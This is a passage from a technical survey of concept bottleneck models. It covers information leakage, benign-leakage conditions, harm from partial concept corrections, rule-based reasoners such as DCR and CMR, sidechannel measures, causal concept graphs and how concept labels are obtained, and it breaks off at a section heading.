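*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the usual training loss. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept, but nothing penalizes it for containing more. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole photograph and still minimize the concept loss.

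Their minimal CBM adds the missing penalty. If $Z_j$ is the representation of concept $j$, the aim is to minimize

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information that $Z_j$ contains about the input $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. The penalty is zero if the representation depends only on the concept. This condition allows a unit to distinguish birds with black wings from birds without them, but not two black-winged birds from each other.

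Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues minimize an approximation. For a yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes a number $m_j(x)$, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each concept has two fixed targets, $t_j = 3$ for "present" and $t_j = -3$ for "absent". The full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j \mathcal L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j(x) - t_j\big)^2.$$

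The last term pulls the unit's value towards 3 for every photograph with the concept and towards −3 for every photograph without it. The unit could still encode the species by using 2.9 for one black-winged bird and 3.1 for another, but the noise would hide most of that difference. Larger differences would be easier to detect through the noise but would increase the penalty. The targets also simplify corrections, since a person can set the unit to 3 for "present" or −3 for "absent". A plain CBM that passes logits has no obvious values to use, so Koh and colleagues used percentiles.

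To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties relevant to the label out of the list of concepts. They measured how much the model's representations revealed about each omitted property beyond what the true concepts revealed, as a percentage of the total uncertainty about that property. They used two collections of images of simple objects (MPI3D and Shapes3D), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the CUB birds and the AwA2 animals. The table gives these percentages for the CEM and for the minimal CBM with a weak and a strong penalty.

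| Data | Leakage, CEM | Leakage, weak penalty | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, CEM | Task accuracy, weak penalty | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 43.2 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 15.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.1 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

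On the two datasets of simple objects, the strong penalty removed all measurable leakage, but task accuracy collapsed. An autoregressive CBM, which passes only zeros and ones to the label predictor, reached 24.2% and 29.7% on the same tasks, so the collapse shows that the named concepts contain little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, because the earlier accuracy came from information outside the concepts.

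On CUB, accuracy was 77.4% with a medium penalty, so only the strongest setting clearly reduced it. But the penalty also removed little leakage there, with the measured figure falling from 3.9% for the CEM to 2.4%, each uncertain by about one point. A plain CBM leaked about as much as the CEM by this measure, at 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty left most of the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on such varied images.

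The measure can also miss leakage. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, the minimal CBM scored only 2.5% for leakage but classified every shape correctly. The concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%, so the units must have carried a lot of information about the shape. The leakage score was low because it covers only the withheld properties, here the floor and wall colours.

Another result suggests that CEMs retain more information than they need to predict the label. Almudévar and colleagues also withheld a property that was irrelevant to the label, such as the orientation of a Shapes3D scene. The CEM's vectors removed 40.9% of the uncertainty about orientation, nearly as much as an ordinary network's representations (42.7%) and twice as much as a plain CBM's (20.6%). All three versions of the minimal CBM removed none.

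The penalty hardly affected concept accuracy. On CUB, it was 96.3% for the CEM and 95.8% for the minimal CBM with the strong penalty. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the minimal CBMs with weak and medium penalties responded better to corrections than plain, autoregressive and stochastic CBMs. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, all responded about equally well.

### Limiting information about the input

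Galliamov and colleagues, whose penalty raised accuracy on CUB, also set out to reduce leakage. In the version that estimates mutual information directly, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \mathcal L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, I(X; \hat C),$$

where $\hat C$ stands for all the concept representations together and $\beta$ is 0.5. A second version replaces the last term with a bound that depends on the entropy of the concepts.

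Almudévar and colleagues penalize only information beyond the true concept. A penalty on $I(X;\hat C)$ also applies to legitimate information, because a unit that correctly records black wings necessarily contains information about the photograph. The concept and task losses therefore have to preserve the information the model needs.

On CUB, the penalty lowered the oracle impurity score, which measures leakage between concepts, from 4.7 to 2.0 for a soft CBM and from 8.7 to about 6.1 for IntCEM. With a random half of the concepts missing, IntCEM's score rose to 18.3 without the penalty and 14.0 with it. The penalty reduced leakage but didn't remove it, and with all concepts available the penalized IntCEM still scored higher than the soft CBM without a penalty. These scores are comparable only within the experiment, since the 2023 figure for IntCEM on CUB was several times higher.

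It is less clear why the penalty works. For IntCEM, the estimated information about the input fell, as intended. But plain CBMs retained more information about the input with the penalty than without it, the opposite of what the loss should produce. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information along with the rest, and that the penalty makes the compression more selective. They tried six values of $\beta$ without a conclusive result, so the experiments don't show that a stronger penalty leads to less leakage.

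The penalty may barely reduce accuracy because it leaves much of the extra information in place. When the concepts are incomplete, removing all of that information would limit accuracy to what the concepts alone allow.

### The case for keeping some of it

Espinosa Zarlenga points out that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage is inaccurate however well its designers train it. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that models with concepts chosen in advance often perform significantly worse than ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for interpretability, and concludes that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

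Controlled leakage needs a definition. Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Together, the residuals $R$ must contain everything about the label that the input reveals and the concepts don't. For the lizard and the salamander, which have the same concept labels, the residuals must supply the missing bit of information. The second condition is localization:

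$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The correctable part must add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the residual already recorded whether an animal has four legs, the unit for "four legs" would add nothing, and the label predictor could ignore a correction.

A hybrid CBM has an obvious division because its named units are separate from its free ones, but a CEM has no obvious division. If we treat the probability as the correctable part and the two vectors as the residual, localization fails for every concept that matters to the label, because the model computes the probability from the vectors and so the probability can't add any information to them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that localization is hard to enforce in models without an explicit division.

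Sufficiency is easier to train for. The full-intervention loss is the ordinary task loss after a training program has set every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathcal L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

After a full correction, the label predictor $f$ receives the true concepts and the residuals. If it makes the best possible use of them, the cross-entropy loss equals the remaining uncertainty about the label:

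$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which depends only on the data, so it can reduce the loss only by increasing $I(Y; R \mid C)$, the quantity that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections leave the residuals unchanged.

Independent training of a plain CBM uses only the full-intervention loss to train the label predictor. RandInt approximates this loss by correcting only some of the concepts, which may explain why CEMs trained with it respond to corrections. CEMs also responded to corrections when Espinosa Zarlenga replaced RandInt with the full-intervention loss.

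Nothing in the loss directly enforces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the concept value that a correction supplies is simpler than encoding the concept again in the residual. As evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, but with the full-intervention loss applied to 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer. The network became more accurate when given true concept values. The neurons also came to track their assigned concepts, scoring 80.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. That is far below the scores of models with a concept loss, so a model can respond well to corrections and still provide a poor explanation.

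The method has limits when data are scarce. On a scene dataset with 717 classes and about 20 photographs per class, free units can memorize the training images. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the free units at each training step.

### What the 22-concept test measures

Espinosa Zarlenga's main test of interpretability uses the version of CUB with 22 concepts. It compares an independent CBM, which leaks very little, with a hybrid CBM that has 500 free units and is trained with the full-intervention loss.

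| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with full-intervention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept score (50 is guessing) | 93.90 | 93.65 |
| Top-five weights shared with the independent CBM | 4.45 (second training run) | 4.31 |

The last row compares the linear label predictors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent CBMs that started from different random weights shared slightly more. A hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss shared 2.01 with the independent CBM. Lists of other lengths gave similar results. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the non-leaky one does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

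The accuracy gap somewhat overstates the benefit of leakage, because some of the independent CBM's errors come from wrongly predicted concepts rather than missing ones. But after several corrections, the hybrid was also more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts correct, so the free units must supply information that the concepts lack.

None of these measures shows that a user could reconstruct the hybrid's reasoning. The concept score evaluates only the displayed values, not what else affects the label. The overlap in weights is more relevant, but it ignores how much the other inputs contribute in total. Suppose both models give their largest weights, 4 each, to the same five concepts, and the hybrid also gives each of its 500 free units a weight of 0.5. The overlap is then five out of five. Yet if 100 free units rise by 1, the label's score rises by 50, while the five concepts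 together can change it by at most 20. Free units can also take values far outside the concepts' range of 0 to 1, so even a small weight can have a large effect.

The accuracy figures show that the other inputs matter. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid named the right species and the independent CBM named a wrong one, although both recognised the concepts about equally well. A more direct test would be to replace the free units with their average values and count how many labels change.

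Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts make every explanation partial, including a non-leaky model's. This is true of explanations of the bird's species, since 22 concepts can't show why a bird belongs to one species rather than another with the same concept labels. But it isn't true of explanations of the model's calculation, because an independent CBM with a linear predictor computes its label from the displayed values alone. A user can therefore repeat the whole calculation, including its mistakes, whereas repeating the hybrid's calculation would also require 500 unnamed numbers.

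In the cancer example, a non-leaky model would give two patients with identical biopsy concepts the same recommendation, which might be wrong for the one with metastases. A clinician who knew about the metastases from a scan would know that the model hadn't used that information, and could adjust the recommendation. A leaky model's recommendation might already account for the metastases, and the clinician couldn't tell whether it did. The leaky model could therefore be more accurate on its own but harder to combine with other knowledge. If nobody has further information about the case, any gain in accuracy matters more, and the model's partial explanation is still more useful than none.

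### Harm from partial corrections

The case for benign leakage also depends on corrections being safe. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) question whether sufficiency and localization ensure this. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the paper, had already written that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because the model's response to a correction also depends on the label predictor. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a wrong concept can increase the average error by any amount, even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

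Their proof constructs a model with one named concept $C$ and one unnamed relevant factor $U$. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is a number, $Y = C + bU$. The encoder's predicted concept $\hat C$ is occasionally wrong. Its single free unit stores whether $U$ differs from the predicted concept (1 if it does, 0 if not), rather than $U$ itself. The label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing the free unit with the concept value.

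This works as long as both values come from the encoder. If a person corrects the concept, the free unit is still based on the old, wrong value, so the predictor recovers the wrong $U$. The table shows such a case with $b = 10$, where the concept is present and the unnamed factor is absent.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value (truth: 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Free unit | 0 | 0 |
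| Recovered value of $U$ (truth: 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted label (truth: 1) | 0 | 11 |
| Squared error | 1 | 100 |

If the encoder is wrong in 1% of cases, correcting all its mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. The conditions for benign leakage still hold almost exactly. Localization is perfect because the concept value adds one bit of information about the label to what the free unit provides, as the true concept would. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. Lowering the error rate shrinks this gap further, and increasing $b$ can make the harm arbitrarily large.

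The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training produces them. In this example, the full-intervention loss would penalize the large error after the correction. The encoder could avoid the penalty by storing $U$ directly in the free unit, and corrections would then help. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to defining safe leakage by the two conditions than to using the loss.

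The loss has a different weakness, which is that it tests the model only after every concept is correct. A clinician or birdwatcher would usually correct a few concepts and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set $S$ of concepts as the resulting change in average task loss, and they add a monotonicity loss that penalizes any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

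$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss for one training example after the concepts in $S$ are set to their true values, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The training program draws $S$ and $i$ at random, so the penalty covers both early and late corrections. The penalty changes the free units and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce it by altering those predictions in ways that make them less accurate.

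Verghese and colleagues first trained hybrids on artificial data with five named concepts, so they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either extra loss, 84% of these orders included a point at which the hybrid did worse than with no correction. Both the harm after full correction and the share of harmful orders increased as the label depended more on unnamed concepts.

For CUB, they drew 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 original attributes and trained three hybrids on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without an extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With the full-intervention loss, it lowered the task loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction paths still included a harmful intermediate state. Adding the monotonicity loss reduced that share to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.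 The squared error of the concept predictions was 0.141 without an extra loss, 0.156 with the full-intervention loss and 0.146 with both losses.

The percentages measure how often harm occurred, but not how serious it was. A path counted as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate state was more than 0.00000001 above its starting value. With the full-intervention loss alone, the largest increase along the sampled paths averaged 0.0054, a relative drop of about 0.5% in the typical probability of the correct species. The monotonicity loss cut this increase to 0.0004. Because the losses are averaged over all test photographs, a path counted as safe can still worsen predictions for individual birds. Some of the harm may also come from incorrect corrections, because the original CUB attribute labels are noisy.

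All of these experiments used hybrid CBMs, whose free units stay the same when a person corrects a concept. In a CEM, a correction selects a different vector, so the extra information changes too. RandInt also trains a CEM with only some concepts corrected, which the full-intervention loss does not do. Partial corrections might therefore harm CEMs less than they harm these hybrids, or in different ways, and researchers would need to repeat the tests on CEMs to find out. The monotonicity loss would be easy to apply to CEMs because it only compares the model's predictions before and after a correction.

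## Can the step from concepts to prediction be made readable?

Making corrections safer doesn't show a user how the model gets from concept values to a label. That step is easy to read in a plain CBM with a linear label predictor, because each weight shows how much one named property counts for or against one species. On CUB, each species has 112 such weights.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose a linear predictor for CEMs for the same reason, but it has 1,792 weights per species, and each one multiplies an unnamed coordinate of a learned vector. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vector for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5. They point out that a decision tree would be no more readable than a linear layer, because its branches would test the same unnamed numbers.

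A concept's total contribution does have a name, but it can differ between photographs even when the model gives the concept the same probability in each, as the earlier example of "large" showed. It can even change sign. Suppose the vectors have two numbers and the model is certain that two birds are both yellow.

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yellow" | 1 | 1 |
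| Vector for "yellow" | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Weights for "goldfinch" | (3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| Contribution to "goldfinch" | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

Being yellow counts in favour of "goldfinch" for the first bird and against it for the second. Both figures describe the calculation correctly, but the difference comes from the network that computed the vectors.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) names the two properties involved. A model has functional interpretability if people can read the function that produces the label, such as a linear layer, a logic rule or a small decision tree. It has representation interpretability if every input to this function has a human meaning. By these definitions, a CEM with a linear predictor has only functional interpretability, and a plain CBM with a deep network as its label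 predictor has only representation interpretability.

### A logic rule for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the concept vectors but uses them only to construct a logic rule. It then computes the label by applying the rule to the concept probabilities. For each class, two small networks process every concept's vector. One outputs the concept's role $\phi_i$, which is 1 if the rule requires the concept to be present and 0 if the rule requires its absence. The other outputs the concept's relevance $\psi_i$, which is 0 if the rule ignores the concept.

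The rules use fuzzy logic, in which statements can have any truth value between 0 and 1. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues chose, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If $\hat p_i$ is the concept's probability, the calculation is

$$\ell_i = \min\big\{\max(1-\phi_i,\ \hat p_i),\ \max(\phi_i,\ 1-\hat p_i)\big\}, \qquad \hat y = \min_i\, \max(1-\psi_i,\ \ell_i).$$

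The first formula gives $\hat p_i$ when the role is 1 and $1-\hat p_i$ when it is 0. The second sets irrelevant concepts to 1, so they can't lower the minimum. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the method with the rule that something is a banana if it is yellow and not round, whether or not it is soft. The table applies this rule to a fruit, using invented probabilities.

| | Soft | Round | Yellow |
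|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $\hat p_i$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Role $\phi_i$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Truth value $\ell_i$ | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Relevance $\psi_i$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value in the rule | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The model's score for "banana" is the smallest value in the last row, 0.8. A user can see that the fruit's shape limits the score, and that a probability of 0.6 for "round" would lower it to 0.4.

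DCR can recover known rules. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, it learned, for example, that a sum of 17 requires a nine and an eight, in either order. It was 97.4% accurate without concept labels, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that received the correct rules in advance.

Its rules can still be longer than necessary. A setting called the temperature controls how many concepts count as relevant. Barbiero and colleagues set it to 100 for the artificial tasks and CelebA, which by their formula gives every concept a relevance of almost exactly 1. As a result, one of the published rules for the Trigonometry task requires all three concepts, although the label depends only on the first two hidden numbers.

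In another test, Barbiero and colleagues trained DCR on three facial attributes in CelebA and tested it with the third, fourth and fifth most frequent attributes, two of which it had not been trained on. DCR still worked well, while models that used only concept probabilities did little better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the extra information in the vectors. DCR's success therefore also shows how much of the decision can depend on the choice of rule.

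### Who chooses the rule?

In the banana example, changing the relevance of "soft" from 0 to 1 would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.3, even with every concept value unchanged. Debot and Marra object that users can't see why DCR chose one rule over another. In their example, all five concepts are present and the rule requires all five. A rule that required only the first two would produce the same output, and so would a rule that always outputs "yes". In the last case, the network that constructed the rule would have made the decision without the concepts.

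DCR also constructs a new rule for every input, so nobody can read all its rules before using it. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge this and use "or" to join the rules from all training examples into one long statement, which only approximates the model's overall behavior.

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, address the second problem with a fixed rulebook. Their model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns a limited number of rules during training. For each input, a selector network assigns a probability $p(s \mid x)$ to each rule $s$, and the model computes

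$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_i t_{s,i}.$$

The factor $t_{s,i}$ is $\hat p_i$ if rule $s$ requires concept $i$, $1-\hat p_i$ if it requires the concept to be absent, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

Because the rulebook is fixed, people can prove facts about the model before using it. For example, if the only two rules for "raven" are "black wings" and "black wings and no striped breast", the model can't predict "raven" for a bird without black wings, whichever rule the selector chooses. Debot and colleagues used a computer to verify that a CMR trained on CelebA would never label a bald person as having wavy hair. The guarantee applies to the predicted concepts, so the model could still make this mistake if the concept encoder failed to detect that the person was bald.

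People can also edit the rulebook. On the digit task, Debot and colleagues gave the model too few rules to cover all cases, and it learned wrong ones. When they added correct rules halfway through training, the model started to use them and corrected its own.

The choice of rule remains opaque, however. For a bird with black wings and a striped breast, one of the two rules above says "raven" and the other doesn't, so the selector decides. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for the selector to produce any label, whatever the concepts are:

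1. Always answer "yes".
2. Answer "yes" if every concept is present.
3. Answer "yes" if every concept is absent.

The selector picks the first rule to produce a "yes". To produce a "no", it picks the second rule if any concept is absent and the third if all are present. The proof shows that CMR can in theory be as accurate as an ordinary network, but the rules of a model that worked this way would not explain its predictions. Debot and colleagues therefore add a training term that favours rules resembling the concept values of the positive examples they apply to. This makes the rules more meaningful but does not explain why the selector picks a particular rule.

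They also compared CMR with DCR and a CEM, giving all three hard concepts. The table shows task accuracy in percent, except for CUB, where the score measures how well the model ranks the correct answers and random guessing scores 50.

| Task | Linear CBM | CEM | DCR | CMR | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.0 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Sum, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
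| Odd or even digit | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| CelebA, three attributes | 49.0 | 65.4 | 35.7 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 45.2 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| CUB | 50.6 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

DCR nearly matches the CEM on digits but is 30 percentage points behind on CelebA and 16 behind on the reviews. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against DCR, since its first author also co-wrote the CMR paper. CMR matches or beats the CEM on most tasks and is only about two points behind on CelebA. The CUB results are weak evidence for any of the models, because even the network without concepts scored only 64.1.

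*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) uses a decision tree instead of a rulebook. It groups similar classes into branches and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. The scores for these concepts determine the next branch, so no separate network selects a rule. A concept such as "doors" can contribute to the label "cat" through a chance correlation in a flat model, but in the tree it can do so only if it belongs to a branching point on the way to "cat". The trees were as accurate as flat models with the same number of concepts. They also gained less from random concepts, which Tapli and colleagues had shown can support high accuracy in linear models. But the trees use a single score for each concept, so they don't make a CEM's vectors readable.

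### Measuring reliance on unnamed information

Debot and Marra treat the CEM, DCR and CMR as versions of one design. In each, the label depends on the concepts and on a sidechannel, which is any other information the model computes from the input. The sidechannel is the "present" and "absent" vectors in a CEM, the constructed rule in DCR, and the selector's choice in CMR.

To measure how much a model relies on its sidechannel, they run it twice on each input. The first run is normal. In the second, called bottleneck mode, they replace the sidechannel with a value that is the same for every input, such as its average over the training data. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same:

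$$\mathrm{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb 1\big[\hat y_{\text{normal}}(x) = \hat y_{\text{bottleneck}}(x)\big].$$

In the goldfinch example, the average of the two "yellow" vectors is (1.5, 1.5), which contributes 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 to the score. If "yellow" is the only concept and the model answers "goldfinch" when the score is positive, the first bird keeps its label and the second changes from "no" to "yes", so the SIS is 50%. With 1,000 test images, the statistical bound that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, though their own example gives 2 points.

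They tested the models on CelebA, where the concepts were insufficient to predict the labels, and on adding two digits, where they were sufficient. Their CEM used hard concepts and a label predictor with several layers instead of the usual linear one. When trained only for accuracy, it had a low SIS, as did the other models. Models with flexible label predictors relied on the sidechannel even for adding digits, where the concepts alone were enough.

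The low scores may be partly due to the test itself. An average vector can be unlike any vector the label predictor received in training, so a label might change because the input is unusual. Tests that remove pixels from an image have a similar problem.

Debot and Marra also turned the score into a training penalty on the difference between the normal and bottleneck predictions. On the digit task, models with flexible label predictors could then be accurate while hardly using the sidechannel. On CelebA, raising the SIS reduced accuracy somewhat. The penalty also made the models respond better to corrections. The comparison somewhat favours the penalized models, because their bottleneck mode used a fixed value learned in training, while the others used an average.

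A readable label predictor can increase reliance on the sidechannel. A linear layer can't solve XOR from the two concepts alone, but it can if the sidechannel supplies "first but not second" and "second but not first". On the digit task, DCR and a linear model with extra units were either accurate or independent of the sidechannel, but not both. CMR had the same difficulty, although several rules together could express the task. When Debot and Marra added rules from a decision tree, CMR came close to perfect on both accuracy and independence.

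The penalty made the linear model's weights more informative. Many of the largest weights for predicting whether a CelebA face is young had belonged to unnamed units, but with the penalty, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". Accuracy on CelebA fell only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%.

### Concepts that depend on one another

All the explanations so far treat the concepts as separate reasons for the label. *Causal Concept Embedding Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Causal Concept Graph Models*, argues that this is often unrealistic. Its example is an insurance premium that depends on smoking and health conditions. In a plain CBM, changing "smoker" does not change the predicted health conditions, even though smoking affects health.

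Their model learns a graph in which arrows lead from some concepts to others and to the label. The network computes a vector for each concept from the input, and then predicts the concept from this vector and from its parents, the concepts with arrows leading to it. Suppose that the model computes

$$\text{bronchitis} = 0.2 + 0.6 \cdot \text{smoker}, \qquad \text{premium} = \text{smoker} + 2 \cdot \text{bronchitis}.$$

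For a smoker, "bronchitis" is 0.8 and the premium is 2.6. Setting "smoker" to 0 lowers "bronchitis" to 0.2 and the premium to 0.4. A plain CBM with the same premium formula would leave "bronchitis" at 0.8 and predict 1.6. If a user instead sets "bronchitis" to 0, the model removes the arrow from "smoker" to "bronchitis" and leaves "smoker" unchanged. Setting a variable and cutting the arrows leading into it is called a do-intervention.

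The graph lets a user trace a chain of reasons, such as smoking raising the premium partly through bronchitis, and ask what the model would have predicted for a non-smoker. Correcting one concept can also improve the predictions of several later ones. Dominici and colleagues report that the model is about as accurate as models without such a graph. However, each concept's prediction still depends on its own vector as well as its parents, so the graph doesn't account for everything that affects the label.

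The arrows, like interventions on a plain CBM, describe the model's behaviour, not causes in the world. Dominici and colleagues note that a model could predict heart attacks well by inferring smoking from lung cancer, even though smoking causes lung cancer.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for making the arrows match real causes. Otherwise, a reader could mistake a cough for a cause of lung cancer because the model lists it as a reason for the diagnosis. The method first uses an algorithm to find which concepts are connected in the data. Data alone often can't determine the direction of an arrow, so the method uses a large language model with retrieved documents to settle the unclear cases. It queries the language model ten times about each connection and keeps the most frequent answer. The explanation is therefore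 only as reliable as these answers, unless experts supply the graph.

Each concept with parents is then a weighted sum of their values:

$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j.$$

The formula is linear, but a separate network computes new weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ for each input. This makes the model flexible enough to match the accuracy of ordinary networks and other concept models. It also means that "smoker" can raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another with the same concept values.

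*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) combines a graph with CMR's rulebook. The model predicts a few concepts directly from the input and derives the others through logic rules, so most concept values also have an explanation. For instance, a user could see that the model inferred "bronchitis" from "smoker" and "cough". A neural network still selects each rule, using the parent concepts and a vector computed from the input.

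## Where do the concept labels come from, and how far can they be trusted?

Even a readable rule such as "large and black wings, so raven" misleads a user if the model's value for "black wings" depends on something other than black wings. The concept encoder learns what a name means mainly from the labels in its training data. If images are labelled "boat" whenever they show water, the encoder learns to detect water, and every weight or rule that uses "boat" then describes the effect of water.

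The standard bird labels, from the CUB dataset, are assigned by species rather than by photograph, so a sparrow photographed from behind can carry the label "striped breast". Many models reach a concept accuracy of about 95% on CUB, but this figure measures agreement with the species labels. It can't show whether an encoder has detected the breast or recognised the species.

### Labels from people

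Human labelling is expensive because every image needs a label for every concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used 28,470 labels to train an encoder for only six bird concepts. One concept list for CIFAR-100 has 892 entries, so labelling the dataset's 60,000 images would take about 53.5 million labels. At about four cents per confirmed label, the price Kumar and colleagues paid in 2009, that would cost over two million dollars.

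Some concepts are also hard to label however much is spent on annotation. Bogani and colleagues contrast bird features, which people can identify fairly objectively, with cues in emails such as "time pressure", which are somewhat subjective. Two careful annotators can disagree about such a cue without either making an obvious mistake.

Post-hoc CBMs (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) can reuse concept labels from a separate image collection. The method freezes a trained network, uses the labelled images to learn a direction for each concept, and trains a predictor to infer the class from the resulting concept scores. It resembles TCAV, except that the concept scores produce the prediction. The developer needs no new concept labels, but a direction for "striped" learned from pictures of fabric may not identify a bird's striped breast.

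### A label-free pipeline, step by step

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced the label-free CBM in 2023. It needs class labels but no human concept labels. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* and Tapli and colleagues describe it, the training works as follows:

1. A language model, originally GPT-3, receives the class names and lists features that could help to recognise each class.
2. A filter removes unsuitable entries. For CUB, 370 concepts remained.
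3. CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text, converts each training photograph and each concept phrase into a vector. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is the concept's score for that photograph.
4. A linear layer on top of a frozen image network learns to reproduce these scores.
5. The training program standardizes the concept values and fits a sparse linear label predictor, in which most weights are zero.

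For a photograph with vector $v$ and a phrase with vector $t$, the score in the third step is

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}.$$

As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a crow has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "black wings" has (1, 0) and "a loud, harsh cry" has (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the scores are 0.8 for the wings and 0.96 for the cry. The score measures how well a phrase goes with an image, so a phrase about crows can score highly on a crow photograph even if it describes a sound, which a photograph can't show.

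Such phrases do get through the filters. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from the published concept sets for CUB. The label-free set contains "A loud, harsh cry" and "A Mohs hardness of 10" (the hardness of diamond). Another method's set includes "A trackpad or mouse".

After standardization, a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average for the training images, and no particular value means the concept is absent. A person who wants to correct a concept therefore has no obvious number to enter.

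Later methods vary the third step. Language in a Bottle, or LaBo, passes CLIP's scores directly to the label predictor. VLG-CBM instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, to produce yes-or-no labels with a box around each detection.

### Concepts discovered inside a network

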